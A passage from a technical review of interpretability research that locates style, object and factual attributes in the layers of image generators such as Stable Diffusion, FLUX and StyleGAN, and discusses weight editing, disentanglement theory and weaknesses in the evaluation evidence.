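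OpenJourney, a fine-tuned model, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same design. Basu and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the training pictures. This is weak evidence, because fine-tuning starts from weights that are already arranged. Comparing two models trained separately from scratch would be a better test.

One study found style spread over many layers of Stable Diffusion and the next found it in two, but their tests measure different things. Causal tracing finds layers whose activations are enough to restore an attribute, while prompt switching finds layers that need to receive the attribute from the prompt. A statement such as "style is in layer 8" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which test was used.

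#### Transformers

The locations in diffusion transformers also vary. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much the words for a celebrity, landmark, animal or artist contribute to the image patches in each block. The contribution of word j to patch i is

cont(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ · vⱼʰ · W_oʰ ‖

where h counts the attention heads, a is the strength of attention, v is the word's value vector and W_o converts the result into the form the block adds to the patch. The researchers then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt and checked whether the subject disappeared.

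A few blocks had most of the influence in SANA, while influence was more spread out in PixArt-α. Results also varied within each model. In FLUX, neutralising the top blocks removed celebrities, places and copyrighted characters more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists, but Picasso's style typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. A user who wants to edit style would therefore need to choose the blocks separately for each artist.

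Layer positions match better between closely related models. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that the link between words and image regions was especially strong at layer 9 in both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, but at layers 12 and 17 in FLUX. *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) studied the average of a block's activations over all image patches. In early denoising steps, this average is nearly the same whatever the random start, and weakening it gives more varied layouts. The blocks where this works are at different positions in different models.

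Consistency across training datasets is harder to judge. StyleGAN2 had a much smaller share of local style channels when trained on bedrooms than when trained on faces, though the counts aren't fully comparable. Selective controls in a face model may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same design separates things in rooms.

### Does editing work in the layers that researchers find?

If a layer holds an attribute, changing its weights should change that attribute. In their 2023 study, Basu and colleagues tested this in the text encoder. They replaced one weight matrix W′ with the matrix W that minimises

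Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

Here kᵢ is the matrix's input for a phrase such as "Van Gogh", and vᵢ is the old matrix's output for a replacement such as "painting". The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The equation has an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a second.

The edit worked in the text encoder's first self-attention layer and failed in the other 11. In one test, which updated the model on who the current US president was, the CLIP score for the old president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. These results are good evidence that the tracing found the right layer of the text encoder, but they don't test the order of layers within the U-Net. The researchers expected edits there to be difficult because so many layers could restore each attribute.

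In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues applied a similar edit to the cross-attention layers they had found. The edit could remove styles and objects and update facts in both versions of Stable Diffusion, OpenJourney and SDXL, although removing styles worked less well in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. It failed in DeepFloyd. They think this is because DeepFloyd's text encoder spreads information about the subject over later words, while their edit changes only the subject's last word.

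In Stable Diffusion 1.5's style layers, switching off the 50 or 100 neurons (out of 1,280) that responded most to an artist's name weakened that artist's style. Switching off more neurons also made the picture worse, probably because they affect other attributes too.

Even when tracing identifies a layer as important, another layer may be better to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing results in diffusion models that write text. In one model, the layers with the strongest traced effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified. Image generators could differ in the same way.

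### Diffusion models have no single code to edit

The order of layers may be harder to use in diffusion models because they have no equivalent of StyleGAN's code. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf lists four properties people commonly expect of a latent space. Any point should give a plausible picture, nearby points should give similar pictures, distances between points should match how similar the pictures look, and a change in the space should noticeably change the picture. GANs and VAEs largely meet these expectations, and in both a single code determines almost the entire output.

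A diffusion model has several candidates, each of which falls short:

- The starting noise mainly affects composition, and distances between noise patterns don't reflect how similar the pictures look.
- The text vectors have a large effect, but aren't visually organised. Halfway between a dog and an astronaut on a horse, the model drew the interior of a room.
- The VAE code is closer to a compressed picture than to a set of controls, and random points in it don't give plausible pictures.
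- The U-Net's bottleneck changes at every denoising step, and skip connections carry information around it.

Schaerf concludes that diffusion models divide the work among layers instead of putting everything into one representation. The evidence for the four properties is example pictures, but the argument fits the other results well. In StyleGAN, "changing layer 5" usually means changing its style. In a diffusion model, it could mean changing the layer's prompt, activations or weights, and researchers have found different locations with each.

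Schaerf also disputes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models converge on similar representations because they learn about the same world. In the layer-swapping experiment, diffusion models had similar parts, but in different places. Someone searching a new model would benefit from knowing about these similar parts, but couldn't use them to predict where to look.

### Why training on pictures can't guarantee separate factors

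There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee disentangled factors. Suppose that pictures come from two or more independent factors z₁ to z_d, such as size and colour, so that

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

The theorem states that infinitely many functions f can scramble these factors in a way that can't be detected from the data. The scrambled factors f(z) have exactly the same distribution as z, but changing any one number in z changes every number in f(z).

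The simplest way to see this is with two factors that follow the normal distribution. Let z₁ be size and z₂ be colour, and define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new numbers a and b are also independent and normal. A generator that takes a and b, works out z₁ and z₂, and draws the picture will produce the same pictures equally often. But raising a by 1 raises both size and colour by about 0.71. (A plain 45-degree rotation like this one is enough for two factors. The general proof uses a more elaborate function.)

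No method given only the pictures can determine which version produced them. Locatello explains in his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), that a representation disentangled for one version must therefore be entangled for the other. Zhao and colleagues found a different problem in hierarchical VAEs, where the bottom code alone can be enough to reproduce the data.

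#### What a layer order can add

The theorem doesn't rule out separating kinds of variation with the help of assumptions about the model or the data, and an order of layers is one such assumption. Suppose that a size code enters at an early layer and a colour code enters at a late one that can change only colours. The generator then can't use a and b as its two codes, because b would have to change the size from the late layer.

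However, it doesn't rule out every mixture. Imagine a generator in which the early code e sets an object's size, and the late code l is a random angle on the colour wheel. Let the object's hue be

hue = l + 90° · e

Every hue is still equally likely at every size, so the pictures have the same distribution as if l alone set the hue. However, the early code changes both size and hue, while the late code changes only hue. A layer order can therefore stop late inputs from changing the layout without stopping early inputs from changing colours. Early inputs are hard to constrain because every later layer builds on their results.

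Layer order also can't separate factors that enter at the same layer, such as indoor and natural lighting in the StyleGAN scene study.

Defenders of unsupervised methods can argue that real pictures have more structure than the theorem assumes, and the researchers who proved the theorem partly agree. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally learn a disentangled representation, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem doesn't make unsupervised disentanglement impossible in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to text-to-image models, because they learn from captions, which name objects and colours separately. But it does mean that good separation in a GAN or VAE needs some explanation besides the quality of the model's pictures.

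### Problems with the evidence

#### Judges that mix attributes together

Many of these studies use CLIP to decide whether an attribute has changed. If CLIP associates Van Gogh with sunflowers, its score for his style could fall because the flowers disappeared, even if the brushwork stayed the same. Such associations can make a layer look more or less selective than it is.

Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP and the vision-language model LLaVA less reliable for style, so they use a measure designed for style instead. B-LoRA and *SplitFlux* avoid part of the problem by testing colour. Their scores are more trustworthy as a result, but support a narrower claim, because brushwork and texture may not follow the same pattern as colour.

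People have checked some of the results. In the 2024 study by Basu and colleagues, five people compared 132 pairs of pictures and confirmed the expected change in 92.58 per cent of their judgements. They were asked whether the chosen attribute had changed, so the check supports the reported locations of the layers but gives much less evidence about whether everything else stayed the same.

#### Good examples chosen from many

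*GANSpace* has 512 directions, and a face generator with 18 layers has 171 possible ranges of neighbouring layers, which gives 87,552 possible edits. If one in a thousand looked selective by chance, there would be about 88 to display. The researchers found their edits by hand, so the published examples show that selective edits exist but not how common they are. The same applies to the small selection of FLUX.1 features shown.

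For someone who just wants an editing tool, a control for hair colour is useful if it works on new faces, however many other controls the researchers rejected. Those rejections are more of a problem for claims about what a layer does in general. Prompt switching has an advantage here because Basu and colleagues tried every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and reported all the scores, but their method would miss an attribute that depends on layers far apart.

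#### Missing comparisons with random networks

Sparse features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. At the largest size, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. A control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance.

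One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, because most words are rare, and a random network largely preserves that structure. Pictures also have structure, so a random image generator might also yield tidy features for colours and textures.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation.

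Both studies are open to reasonable objections. In one version that Korznikov and colleagues tested, each direction could still move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves some room for learning. More importantly for the order of layers, Heap and colleagues found a difference that depended on depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, but in random models they didn't. A change in the kind of feature from layer to layer is therefore better evidence of learning than a high score in any one layer.

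Both studies used language models, and the feature studies of FLUX.1 and SDXL Turbo seem to examine only trained networks. A comparison with untrained networks would be especially useful for convolutional generators, because their architecture favours coarse structure even before training. Some other image studies, such as Chen and colleagues' probes of Stable Diffusion and the ablation of flaw-causing units in a GAN, do include random baselines.
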